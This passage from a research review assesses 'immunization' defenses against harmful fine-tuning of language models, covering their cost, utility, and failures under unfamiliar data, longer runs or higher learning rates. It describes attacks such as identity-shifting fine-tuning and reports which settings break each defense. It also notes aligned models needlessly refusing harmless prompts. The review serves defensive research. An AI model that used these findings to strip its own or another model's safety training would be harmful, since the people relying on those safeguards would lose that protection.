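A second piece, the Inverse Adapter, undoes the scaling so that the model's outputs don't change. If *W* keeps only the second of two entries and *h* = (3, 2), then *s* is 4 and the scaled representation is (12, 8). Applying *W* to this gives (0, 8), whose squared length is 64, or 4³, so the adapter divides (12, 8) by the cube root of 64 and recovers (3, 2). With the adapter in place, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B answered general questions exactly as accurately as before. Customers can still train the model because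 most harmless examples get past the block; the adapter plays no part in this.

The adapter can't recover *h* when *s* is exactly zero, so the working version only makes *hW* small for harmful examples and adds a rule that sets the gradient to zero when the length of *hW* divided by the length of *h* is below a threshold. This rule appears to provide all the protection, because the scaling followed by its exact inverse returns *h* unchanged, and without the rule the gradient would also pass through both pieces unchanged. The defense is, in effect, a filter for harmful training data built into the model. An attacker who could bypass it would face no other obstacle, but the threat model excludes attacks that delete, bypass or replace the protected part.

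Harmful fine-tuning left the attack success rate unchanged in all six tests. On Llama-3.1-8B with BeaverTails it was 3.5%, compared with 78% for the undefended model. This is less impressive than it looks, because the filter's threshold was set high enough to cover all the harmful examples the provider held, including those used in the attack. The filter therefore blocked every gradient, so the trainable layers could not change. It also let through only 79% of harmless BeaverTails examples with Qwen and 69% with Llama. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples outside the provider's collection can slip through, and that enough of them gradually break the block on other harmful examples too.

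### Why removal is hard to get right

Gradient Immunity, SpecDef and Booster all leave the harmful ability in the released model, so one successful bypass restores it. The strongest argument for removal is that a model that never learned a subject has no such ability to restore. This also explains why the filtered model resisted longest in the relearning test.

Removing harmful knowledge is difficult because it overlaps with harmless knowledge. Much of what someone would need to misuse a virus also appears in textbooks for people who develop vaccines. The filtered model still scored 40.8% on the biosecurity questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because it could work out some answers from the ordinary biology it had kept. Filtering more would lower that score but make the model worse at ordinary biology. For the abusive messages, scams and insults that make up much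 of BeaverTails, there may be no separate body of knowledge to remove. A model that can write a persuasive email to a customer can also write a fraudulent one, and safety training mainly affects whether it does so.

Removal also doesn't last if the attacker has the missing material. At the higher learning rate, the filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps on biology text, roughly twelve times as many as the undefended Llama model needed but still a short training run. The protection from removal depends on how hard the data is to obtain. Hazardous technical knowledge may be scarce, but anyone can collect or write a few hundred examples of a model complying with abusive requests.

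## Does an immunized model stay useful, and what does it cost to make?

A defense that resists harmful training may still not be worth using if the model loses abilities, customers can't adapt it, or it costs too much to make. On the small models that researchers have tested, RepNoise barely changed general ability, and customers' models were at least as accurate with Booster as ordinary ones. Vaccine lowered accuracy by about one point in its designers' tests and by 18 points in a later one.

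### General abilities before fine-tuning

Rosati and colleagues tested the stability of RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat with seven standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.66 | 0.66 |
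| ARC-easy | School science questions | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ethics | Everyday moral judgements | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.64 | 0.63 |

No score moved by more than two points, whereas TAR lowered MMLU by more than ten points on average. In tests, RepNoise generally neither improved nor worsened fairness, needless refusals or resistance to jailbreak prompts, so it would have to supplement a provider's other safeguards.

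Much less is known about the stability of Vaccine and Booster, because their main comparisons measure only the customer's task after fine-tuning. One row in the Vaccine paper, apparently recorded before any user fine-tuning, shows accuracies of 17.6% on SST2, 28.8% on AGNEWS and 2.2% on GSM8K. Guessing between SST2's two labels would give 50%, so the model was probably answering with something else. The paper's main text has no matching row for ordinary alignment, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the problem Vaccine caused.

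### Can customers still adapt the model?

Rosati and colleagues tested trainability on five tasks that convert between text and structured data. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model and the RepNoise model both began between 0.06 and 0.25. After one epoch, their scores were identical on four tasks (0.83, 0.74, 0.53 and 0.25), and on the fifth RepNoise scored 0.67 and the original 0.66. One of the five was the kind of video-game task that the group's earlier, simpler defense had made impossible to learn.

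These runs used a learning rate of 0.00008, the same as in the strongest harmful attack that RepNoise resisted, so the defense doesn't simply stop the model from learning at that rate. The runs don't fully settle whether the model learns as fast as before, because the models were scored only at the end of the epoch. If both had finished learning halfway through, the scores would not show a slower start.

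The team then attacked the models that had just learned these harmless tasks. The original model scored 0.55 to 0.75 for harmfulness, up from 0.47 without the extra training. The RepNoise model scored 0.08 or below after four of the tasks, but 0.27 after the fifth. Rosati and colleagues see this as a sign that harmless training might weaken the defense. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the same model several times would need to test for this.

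### Booster's gain on clean data

After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean SST2 sentences, the Booster model reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the ordinarily aligned model. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the ordinarily aligned model overfitting during alignment and then refusing harmless prompts. They think Booster's extra penalty helps by keeping training from minimizing the alignment loss alone.

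The explanation is plausible, but the gain isn't specific to Booster. Vaccine reached 90.8% on the same clean file and RepNoise 90.3%, so the ordinary model seems to have done unusually badly. Booster's lead over ordinary alignment was also large with a file of only 500 examples (92.7% against 85.4%, with 10% harmful data), but it stayed below 2.5 points with 1,000 examples or more. This fits the idea that a short fine-tuning run can't undo the model's tendency to refuse. Counting the refusals among the roughly 161 sentences that the ordinary model got wrong on clean data would test this directly.

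In the Vaccine experiments, ordinary alignment left no accuracy deficit to recover. It reached 94.2% on clean data, compared with 92.6% for Vaccine. Vaccine's accuracy rose with the share of harmful data, passing ordinary alignment when 20% of the data was harmful (95.0% compared with 94.2%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the artificial shifts slightly impair the customer's task, and that harmful examples remove this impairment along with some of the safety.

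### Are aligned weights a poor place to start?

Later work tested these methods on a harder task and newer models. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, argue that safety training makes a model a bad starting point for learning new tasks. They aligned Llama3-8B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 GSM8K mathematics problems. Accuracy was 42.8%, 41.3% and 41.1%, respectively. When they skipped the alignment stage and trained the base model on the problems and 1,000 safety examples together, accuracy reached 47.6%. The combined run was also safer. With 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 2.0, compared with 16.2 for the best aligned model.

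The gap of about five points is too large to be chance, but the two procedures differ in more than their starting weights. The combined run saw the safety examples during the customer's training, so it had more data at that stage. A run on the mathematics problems alone, starting from the base model, would have isolated the effect of the starting point. The result also applies to ordinary alignment, so it isn't evidence that immunization makes things worse. For that, the immunized models have to be compared with the ordinary one. Ham and colleagues report these results with 10% harmful data:

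| Alignment method | Llama3-8B: harmful score | Llama3-8B: accuracy | Gemma2-9B: harmful score | Gemma2-9B: accuracy | Qwen2-7B: harmful score | Qwen2-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 56.8 | 11.3 | 60.0 |
| RepNoise | 29.9 | 37.0 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 20.0 | 64.4 |
| Vaccine | 5.4 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 52.7 | 12.1 | 63.3 |
| Booster | 5.9 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 57.3 | 10.9 | 68.8 |

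In tests by researchers proposing a rival method, Booster was more accurate than ordinary alignment on all three models. It met the trainability condition in these tests, although it made only Llama3-8B much safer.

Vaccine reduced accuracy most on the models it protected most. On Llama3-8B it lowered the harmful score by 14 points and accuracy by 18. On Gemma2-9B the reductions were five and four points, and on Qwen2-7B Vaccine neither protected the model nor made it less accurate. One explanation is that on Llama3-8B Vaccine slowed both harmful and harmless learning, which the trainability condition is meant to rule out. With 2,500 examples the Vaccine model reached 34.1% accuracy, still below the 39.9% that the ordinary model reached with 1,000, so a customer would have needed more than two and a half times as much data to catch up.

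Slower learning can't explain every result, though. On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, Vaccine cut Llama3-8B's answer quality from 32.7 to 14.4 while the harmful score rose from 23.7 to 55.8. A different perturbation intensity might have worked better on this model, but a provider would have to find it.

*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) cites this work to support its claim that alignment-stage methods often leave a poor starting point, but the two papers share a first author, so the newer one isn't independent support. It reports GSM8K accuracies of 37.9% for RepNoise, 27.4% for Vaccine and 40.0% for Booster, compared with 77.5% for its own method. Most of that gap probably comes from the starting model. The new method began with Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already solved 62.8% of the problems before any customer trained it, while the three immunized models apparently began with the plain base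 version. Ham and colleagues got about 41% after ordinary alignment of the base model, which is close to the RepNoise and Booster scores but not Vaccine's.

### Hours and memory

Huang and colleagues timed each method in the Booster experiments, aligning Llama-2-7B for 10,000 steps:

| Method | Forward and backward passes per step | Alignment time (hours) | Multiple of ordinary time | Peak memory (GB) |
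|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 1 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 49.3 |
| Vaccine | 2 | 1.06 | 2.0 | 50.5 |
| Booster | 3 | 1.86 | 3.4 | 57.9 |
| RepNoise | At least 2, plus work at every layer | 2.69 | 5.0 | 72.5 |

Vaccine's second pass doubles the time. In its own paper, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37.

Booster's slowdown beyond a factor of three presumably comes from measuring the harmful gradient, shifting the weights and then restoring them. Huang and colleagues attribute the extra 8.5 GB to storing three gradients and a batch of harmful data.

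They don't break down RepNoise's running time. Each step processes both a harmful and a safe answer, which would roughly double the work. The rest of the extra time probably comes from computing the noise and ascent terms at all 32 layers. Storing every layer's activations would also explain the extra 23 GB of memory.

TAR's biosecurity model took 48,000 simulated attack steps at 64 examples each, or about three million examples. That is roughly ten times the 300,000 that Booster processes in its 30,000 passes at ten examples each.

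### When paying once is cheaper

Immunization becomes cheaper than a defense that adds time to every request after

number of requests = extra minutes of alignment ÷ extra minutes per request

Booster adds 1.32 hours, or about 79 minutes. *Jailbreak to Protect* gives the time that later-stage defenses add to a fine-tuning run that takes 3.9 minutes without them:

| Defense | What it does for each request | Extra minutes per request | Requests until Booster is cheaper |
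|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstruct | Mixes safety examples into the customer's data | 0.28 | 283 |
| SafeLoRA | Projects the finished weights towards safe directions | 0.89 | 89 |
| Antidote | Disables the weights behind harmful answers | 2.11 | 38 |
| Lisa | Alternates between safety data and customer data | 7.49 | 11 |
| AsFT | Penalizes updates in unsafe directions | 199 | 1 |

These figures are rough, since they combine two laboratories' timings on slightly different models. Lisa added almost eight minutes here but no measurable time in the Booster experiments. If it adds no time, Booster would never catch up with it on total time. The customer runs in the table were also short, at three epochs compared with 20 in the Booster experiments. The extra time taken by defenses that act during training should grow with longer runs, which would favour immunization.

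A provider with thousands of customers would pass any of these thresholds quickly, but some of the alternatives also spread one-time preparation over many requests. The method in *Jailbreak to Protect* takes 30 minutes to prepare once, then adds a quarter of a minute to each request. Booster would take less total time than this method after about 197 requests.

Most of the compute time probably goes to tuning. Huang and colleagues tried about a dozen combinations of Booster's penalty weight and step length. Each one requires a complete alignment run of 1.86 hours, for a total of about 22 hours. A provider can test a setting of a later-stage defense with a single fine-tuning run, which usually takes minutes. With Booster, the provider would have to repeat the 22 hours of tuning whenever it changed its base model.

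### Collecting the harmful data

Vaccine needs no harmful answers, and Booster worked with as few as 50. RepNoise is the most demanding, because it needs both a harmful and a safe answer to each question. Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation because such pairs are more expensive and complicated to collect.

For abusive or insulting text, a provider can download BeaverTails, as most of these researchers did. For anything not already public, someone has to write the harmful answers or get a model to produce them, and someone has to check them. If the collection leaked, attackers could use it to fine-tune models for harm. The standard attack uses only a hundred harmful examples, so 10,000 would supply a hundred such attacks. On weapons-related subjects, the answers would be dangerous even if nobody trained a model on them. *Jailbreak to Protect* recommends strict access controls for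 a similar reason, because its method requires the provider to keep an add-on that makes the model answer harmful requests.

### What small models say about large ones

The ratios in the cost table should carry over to larger models, because the number of passes per step doesn't depend on a model's size, but the hours won't. A company that sells a large model may align it in several stages, including reinforcement learning, on far more than 5,000 examples. Tripling the compute for all of that is harder to justify than adding 79 minutes. The Vaccine paper also lists weak extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback as a limitation. A provider could instead immunize the model in a short final stage, as Rosati and colleagues did when they applied RepNoise to a finished chat model.

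Memory could be a bigger obstacle. The Booster measurements used LoRA, so each gradient was small. If a provider instead updated all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model and stored each number in two bytes, each gradient would take 14 GB. Booster's two additional gradients would take 28 GB, or 280 GB for a model ten times larger.

Side effects are the hardest thing to extrapolate to larger models. A model that scores 46% on MMLU has little advanced knowledge to lose, and none of the seven benchmarks tests long reasoning or extended programming work, where damage to a stronger model might appear first. *Jailbreak to Protect* tested only models with 4 to 13 billion weights and acknowledges that its findings may not hold at the scale of commercial services. Effects varied widely even between models of similar size. Vaccine lowered accuracy by 18 points on Llama3-8B and raised it by three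 on Qwen2-7B.

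## Does protection hold against harmful data the provider did not expect?

Current evidence suggests that protection mostly does not hold against harmful data the provider did not expect. Immunized models resist new examples from the collection the provider trained on, but the protection weakens or disappears when the attacker's examples come from somewhere else. Few researchers have tested this, and some of the tests lack basic controls.

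A provider can use its harmful examples to immunize the model or to train a filter that screens every upload. If immunization stops only data that resembles those examples, it adds little to the filter, so its extra value lies in stopping harmful data the provider did not anticipate. This broader protection also matters when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't filter the fine-tuning data and an attacker can try different datasets until one works.

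Most experiments can't measure protection against unexpected harmful data, because the provider's harmful examples, the attacker's examples and the test questions usually all come from BeaverTails. *Antibody* removed the overlap between these sets but still took its harmful data from an enriched version of BeaverTails.

### RepNoise against increasingly unfamiliar data

Rosati and colleagues tested their RepNoise defense on Llama-2-7B-chat with harmful data increasingly unlike the defender's. In the mildest test, they trained the defense on 5,000 random BeaverTails pairs and attacked with 5,000 others. Harmfulness on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 at the three learning rates, compared with 0.35, 0.76 and 0.74 for the undefended model.

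This protection required a lot of data. When the defender had only 1,000 pairs, five of six attacks with unseen examples raised harmfulness to between 0.60 and 0.73. With 2,500 pairs, only the strongest attack succeeded.

Next, the team left five of the 14 BeaverTails harm categories out of the defense data and attacked with 1,000 examples from a withheld category. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness scores were:

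| Withheld category | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Toxic | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.76 | 0.00 |

At the two lower rates, RepNoise never scored above 0.10. The defense therefore doesn't need to have seen the topic of the attack.

However, a withheld category is still very similar to the rest of the dataset. One language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the harmful answers in every category, in response to questions based on a single earlier collection. If RepNoise had only made it hard to learn Alpaca's way of complying with a bad request, it would still pass all five tests. The categories also overlap, so a defense trained without "violence" was probably still trained on animal abuse. Rosati and colleagues themselves describe these attacks as coming from the distribution the defender had seen.

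HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions, is slightly further from BeaverTails. Its questions are similar but differ in origin and format, and they cover a few new categories such as malware. The set has no answers, so the team generated refusals with the original chat model and harmful answers with a copy fine-tuned on BeaverTails. They checked both by hand, then trained the immunized model on 100 of the harmful pairs for 25 epochs. Harmfulness reached 0.74, about as high as the undefended model gets under any attack in the paper. The harmful answers probably still read much like BeaverTails answers, because a model fine-tuned on BeaverTails wrote them, so a fairly small change in the data was enough to defeat the defense.

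The team contrasts this with the same attack using 100 BeaverTails examples, which left the immunized model at 0.06. That control is weaker than it looks, because the undefended model also reached only 0.06 in a separate test with 100 BeaverTails examples, so an attack this small may not need a defense. The team doesn't report the undefended model's score under the HEx-PHI attack. We can say that RepNoise failed to stop that attack, but not how much the unfamiliar data weakened its protection.

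When the team extended the defense with the other 230 HEx-PHI questions, the same attack produced a score of 0.01. A provider who knows which kind of data to expect may therefore be able to patch the gap cheaply. (The extra training used a learning rate 15 times the usual one, so part of the effect could be damage to the model.)

The largest change was from answering questions to continuing toxic text. The 351 toxic continuations from the team's other main test come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to abusive text. The team immunized one model on each kind of data and attacked it with both:

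| Defense data | Attack data | Lowest learning rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Immunizing on BeaverTails gave almost no protection against toxic text, and at the lowest learning rate it made the attack more effective. Immunizing on only 351 toxic passages blocked the weakest BeaverTails attack and slowed the middle one. It is unclear why the toxic-text defense transferred better, but it used different loss weights and four epochs instead of one, so it may have changed the model more.

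Rosati and colleagues don't consider the cross-domain failure a major limitation, since neural networks generally do worse on unfamiliar data. They advise collecting defense data from every domain the developer wants to block. But they concede that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with an attacker's, which makes that advice hard to follow.

### When the provider and the customer use different sources

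Booster also does worse against unfamiliar data, at least when there isn't much of it. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a rival method, which gives suspicious examples less weight while the customer's model trains. The team took a Booster model aligned with BeaverTails and attacked it with data from two other collections:

| Source of the harmful examples | Harmful score, 10% harmful | Harmful score, 30% harmful |
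|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 8.3 | 40.6 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| AdvBench | 18.2 | 19.5 |

At 10%, the unfamiliar examples did two to three times as much damage as the familiar ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in setup, because the 8.3 is identical to the figure in Booster's own paper and the team probably copied it rather than rerunning the experiment.

At 30%, the familiar examples did the most damage. One explanation is that toxic continuations and AdvBench requests are poor training for answering the BeaverTails questions used for testing in the main experiments. Booster would then be less prepared for the unfamiliar data, but that data would also be a weaker attack. Separating the two effects requires the scores of an ordinarily aligned model under the same attacks.

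*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) makes the broadest comparison. The provider had 5,000 harmful requests from the LAT dataset, each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. The customer's harmful examples came from BeaverTails and normally made up 10% of a file of 1,000 mostly mathematical examples. After fine-tuning on Llama3-8B, the harmful score was 57.2 for RepNoise, 60.9 for Vaccine and 58.1 for Booster, compared with 8.4 for the paper's own method. Ham and colleagues attribute the high scores to the difference between the two harmful datasets, arguing that alignment-stage methods overfit to the provider's data.

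The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The team reports searching for good settings for six other defenses but gives no settings for these three, and a badly tuned Booster can be worse than no defense. They also didn't repeat the test with BeaverTails as the provider's data, which would show how the methods score when the sources match. They don't report how a model with ordinary alignment on LAT performed, or how safe the three immunized models were before the attack. A model that learned to refuse the requests in LAT might have answered many BeaverTails questions even before the attack.

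The same first author's 2025 comparison on Llama3-8B is a rough substitute for the missing control. In it, Vaccine and Booster both scored below 6, and accuracy was close to the 2026 figures. If the earlier experiments took both sides' data from BeaverTails, as most in the field do, the change of source is the most likely reason that both scores rose by more than 50 points. Other settings may have changed too, so the size of its effect would still be uncertain.

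Ham and colleagues' own method didn't need training data that matched the attack. It attaches an add-on that makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the model learns little from the customer's harmful examples, and removes the add-on afterwards. The method's harmful score was 13.5 when the add-on was trained on BeaverTails, the same source as the attack, and 8.4 when it was trained on LAT. Ham and colleagues think the LAT data worked better because it made the add-on more harmful.

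Experiments on image models control the data source more carefully. Li and colleagues (2026) tested two immunization methods, IMMA and CLAMP, that try to stop an image generator from learning a particular artist's style. They measured protection as the percentage by which immunization reduced the attacker's success compared with an attack on the unprotected model. They then replaced the attacker's 20 training images with images from a different generator and changed nothing else. Average protection across five artists fell from 20.0% to 13.3% for IMMA and from 29.5% to 21.3% for CLAMP.

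They also changed the defender's data for the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues. A defender without real examples might generate some from the names of the categories it wants to block, so they immunized an image classifier on synthetic pictures and attacked it with real photographs. Protection fell from 21.0% to 6.7% on one set of car models, from 35.6% to 6.5% on another, and from 5.6% to −5.0% on flowers. The negative score means the immunized model learned the blocked task better than the original did. The same study's language-model test takes its defense, attack and evaluation examples from a single benchmark, so it can't show whether the same happens with text.

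### Do methods that use only safe answers escape the problem?

Vaccine never trains on harmful answers, so in principle it can't overfit to a particular kind. But it still depends on the provider's prompts, and its objective doesn't require the model to keep refusing kinds of requests that those prompts don't cover.

The 2026 comparison gives no sign that Vaccine avoids this problem. Its score of 60.9 was the highest of the three, although the same doubts about settings and controls apply. Its low accuracy in that comparison also suggests that the perturbation intensity was poorly chosen. A better test would align models on LAT with and without Vaccine, then attack each with LAT and then with BeaverTails. If Vaccine lost as much of its advantage as Booster did, the prompts alone would be enough to cause the overfitting.

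Two other methods that avoid some of the harmful data have the same weakness in principle. SDD depends on which harmful prompts the provider collects, and Vulnerability-Aware Alignment depends on the harmful data in its rehearsal run.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Some of the data a provider can't anticipate contains nothing harmful, so a filter that looks for harmful content has little to catch. In an identity-shifting attack, for example, the customer uploads a few conversations in which the model plays an absolutely obedient assistant and receives no dangerous requests.

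Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ten such examples for ten epochs, with and without RepNoise, and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating rose from 1.02 to 4.2 without RepNoise and from 1.03 to 3.4 with it. They conclude that RepNoise defends against the attack, which is generous, since 3.4 is much closer to the undefended model's 4.2 than to the 1.03 before fine-tuning.

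They also trained both models on 52,002 general instructions from Alpaca. The undefended model's rating rose from 1.02 to 1.68, and the RepNoise model's rose from 1.16 to 2.13. Here the RepNoise model was less safe both before and after training, though neither model became very harmful. Both tests used loss weights different from those of the main RepNoise model, so its results could differ.

Fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems can also erode safety. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Llama3-8B-Instruct's harmful score rose from 19.2 to 33.0 after training on 1,000 problems with no harmful examples, compared with 75.2 when a tenth of the examples were harmful. Training on 5,000 or 7,000 problems gave slightly lower scores of 28.2 and 30.8. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also found that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

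Ham and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradients. They estimated a "safety direction" from how the weights change during safety training, then measured whether a training step on new data would move the model along or against it. In the first half of Llama3-8B-Instruct, steps on BeaverTails examples and steps on mathematics problems both moved the weights against the safety direction.

Most immunization methods don't directly address harmful data the provider did not expect. Booster's penalty and RepNoise's noise and ascent terms apply only to harmful answers, so they don't directly limit how training on a mathematics problem affects the model's refusals. Vaccine might cover this case better, because the shifts it trains against don't depend on what kind of data causes them.

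The standard experiments provide little evidence on whether protection holds against unexpected harmful data. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* reports that, after fine-tuning on clean SST2 sentences, models trained with ordinary alignment, Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster all had harmful scores below 2, so there was little harm for a defense to prevent. A useful test would fine-tune immunized models on open-ended instructions or mathematics problems, because training on such data is known to weaken refusals.

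## How much protection depends on training settings the provider fixes?

Much of the published protection depends on how the model is trained on customers' data, which the provider controls. The main results for Vaccine and Booster come from fairly short runs at a low learning rate. Both methods protect less when the run is longer or the learning rate is higher, and Vaccine's advantage can disappear.

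### Who chooses what

These are the default settings for the customer's run in the papers that introduced Vaccine, Booster and BECON:

| Setting | Who sets it | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the file (*n*) | Customer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share (*p*) | Customer | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Learning rate | Provider | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Epochs | Provider | 20 | 20 | 20 |
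| Examples per step | Provider | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| LoRA rank (size of the added matrices) | Provider | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Gradient steps | Both | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 |

The last row follows from the others:

steps = epochs × examples in the file ÷ examples per step

The provider fixes the epochs, but a customer who uploads a bigger file still gets a longer run.

Real customers may control more than the training file. Huang and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service as their example in the Booster paper, but they don't say which training settings customers can change.

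### Larger files and larger harmful shares

In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the harmful share and the file size separately. They report these harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on SST2:

| Examples | Harmful share | Steps | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
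| 1,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 2,000 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 500 | 10% | 1,000 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 | 10% | 3,000 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 10% | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

With 500 examples, Vaccine and Booster both work well. With 2,500, Vaccine is 1.5 points better than ordinary alignment, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the Booster model answers half of the malicious requests.

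A model aligned with Booster was about as harmful after fine-tuning on a file of 2,000 examples as an ordinarily aligned model was after 1,000 (33.6 and 33.7). On this task, then, Booster let the provider accept files about twice as large for the same amount of harm, while Vaccine allowed files only about a tenth larger.

Some of the damage from larger files comes from the extra training steps, not from extra harmful examples. A file of 1,000 examples with a 20% harmful share and a file of 2,000 with a 10% share both contain 200 harmful examples, and the model sees each of them 20 times. The larger file adds only 1,000 harmless sentences, yet it led to a harmful score of 74.0 instead of 61.7 with ordinary alignment, and 33.6 instead of 25.5 with Booster. Pairs of files matched at 50 and at 150 harmful examples show the same pattern for all four methods.

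The optimizer probably explains this. All three teams used AdamW, which rescales each update so its size depends mainly on the learning rate and only weakly on the gradient's length. A batch with one harmful example in ten therefore moves the weights about as far as one with two in ten, and the larger file has twice as many batches.

This weakens one defense of the published results. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues argue that files with a high harmful share are less common because a provider's ordinary screening can spot them more easily. That may be true, but screening for a high share would not catch long files with a low one. In their tests with a 5% share, Vaccine's harmful score rose from 41.4 with 500 examples to 55.4 with 2,500, while ordinary alignment's rose from 49.6 to 61.4. With 1,000 examples, Vaccine scored about 42 for harmful shares between 0% and 5%, 48.2 at 10%,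 and 56.6 at 20%. Ordinary alignment scored 60.0 at 20%.

On mathematics problems, the picture is less favourable to Booster. Huang and colleagues repeated the file-size test on GSM8K with a 10% harmful share:

| Examples | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster | Problems solved, ordinary alignment (%) | Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
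| 1,000 | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| 1,500 | 41.6 | 23.6 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 2,000 | 58.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 19.3 | 21.3 |

Here Vaccine and Booster are about equally safe. Both fail badly by 2,000 examples, although they still beat ordinary alignment by about 20 points.

The amount of alignment data also affects how long the protection lasts. When Huang and colleagues aligned a Booster model on 500 safe examples instead of 5,000, fine-tuning on a file of 2,000 SST2 examples raised its harmful score to 67.3 instead of 33.6. A provider that uses less alignment data would have to limit users to smaller files to keep the same protection.

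### Higher learning rates and more epochs

Rosati and colleagues tested Vaccine alongside RepNoise and found that Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack. They used learning rates three to eight times the one in Vaccine's own experiments, and doubling the lowest of these removed Vaccine's advantage. Raising Vaccine's intensity from 1 to 10 never changed a score by more than 0.05 on their 0-to-1 scale, so in this test the attacker's settings mattered far more than the defender's.

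Security Vectors, a defense that acts during the customer's run, also depended on the learning rate. It trains an add-on with harmful data, then keeps the add-on attached with frozen weights while the customer's data trains the rest of the model. After 1,000 harmful examples, it scored 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, 0.23 at the middle one and 0.52 at the highest.

RepNoise held at all three rates but failed at a higher one. Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed BECON, searched a wider range. They fine-tuned immunized copies of Llama-2-7B with LoRA on purely harmful data, varying the number of epochs:

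| Method | 5 epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

They also varied the learning rate:

| Method | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
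|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 28.5 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Vaccine | 0.9 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Booster | 1.0 | 1.4 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| BECON | 1.1 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 54.5 |

Every defense fails at the strongest settings in both tables. Vaccine has the highest score after 100 epochs, but this is weak evidence that it is really the worst. Each figure comes from one run on 699 test questions, so a score near 55 has a standard error of about two points, not counting variation between runs. Vaccine's increase from 8.3 after 10 epochs to 55.1 after 50 is much too large to be due to chance.

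The five-epoch scores in one table match the scores for a rate of 0.00001 in the other, so the learning-rate tests apparently ran for five epochs and the epoch tests used 0.00001. We can therefore compare a tenfold higher rate with ten times as many epochs. Five epochs at 0.0001 gave Booster a harmful score of 49.1, and 50 epochs at 0.00001 gave 48.8. The two scores were also close for Vaccine (54.4 and 55.1) and BECON (47.9 and 50.2), but not for RepNoise (54.5 and 43.4).

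The match makes sense for AdamW because the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly limits how far the weights can move. A provider that caps the epochs but lets customers choose the learning rate therefore does little to limit that movement.
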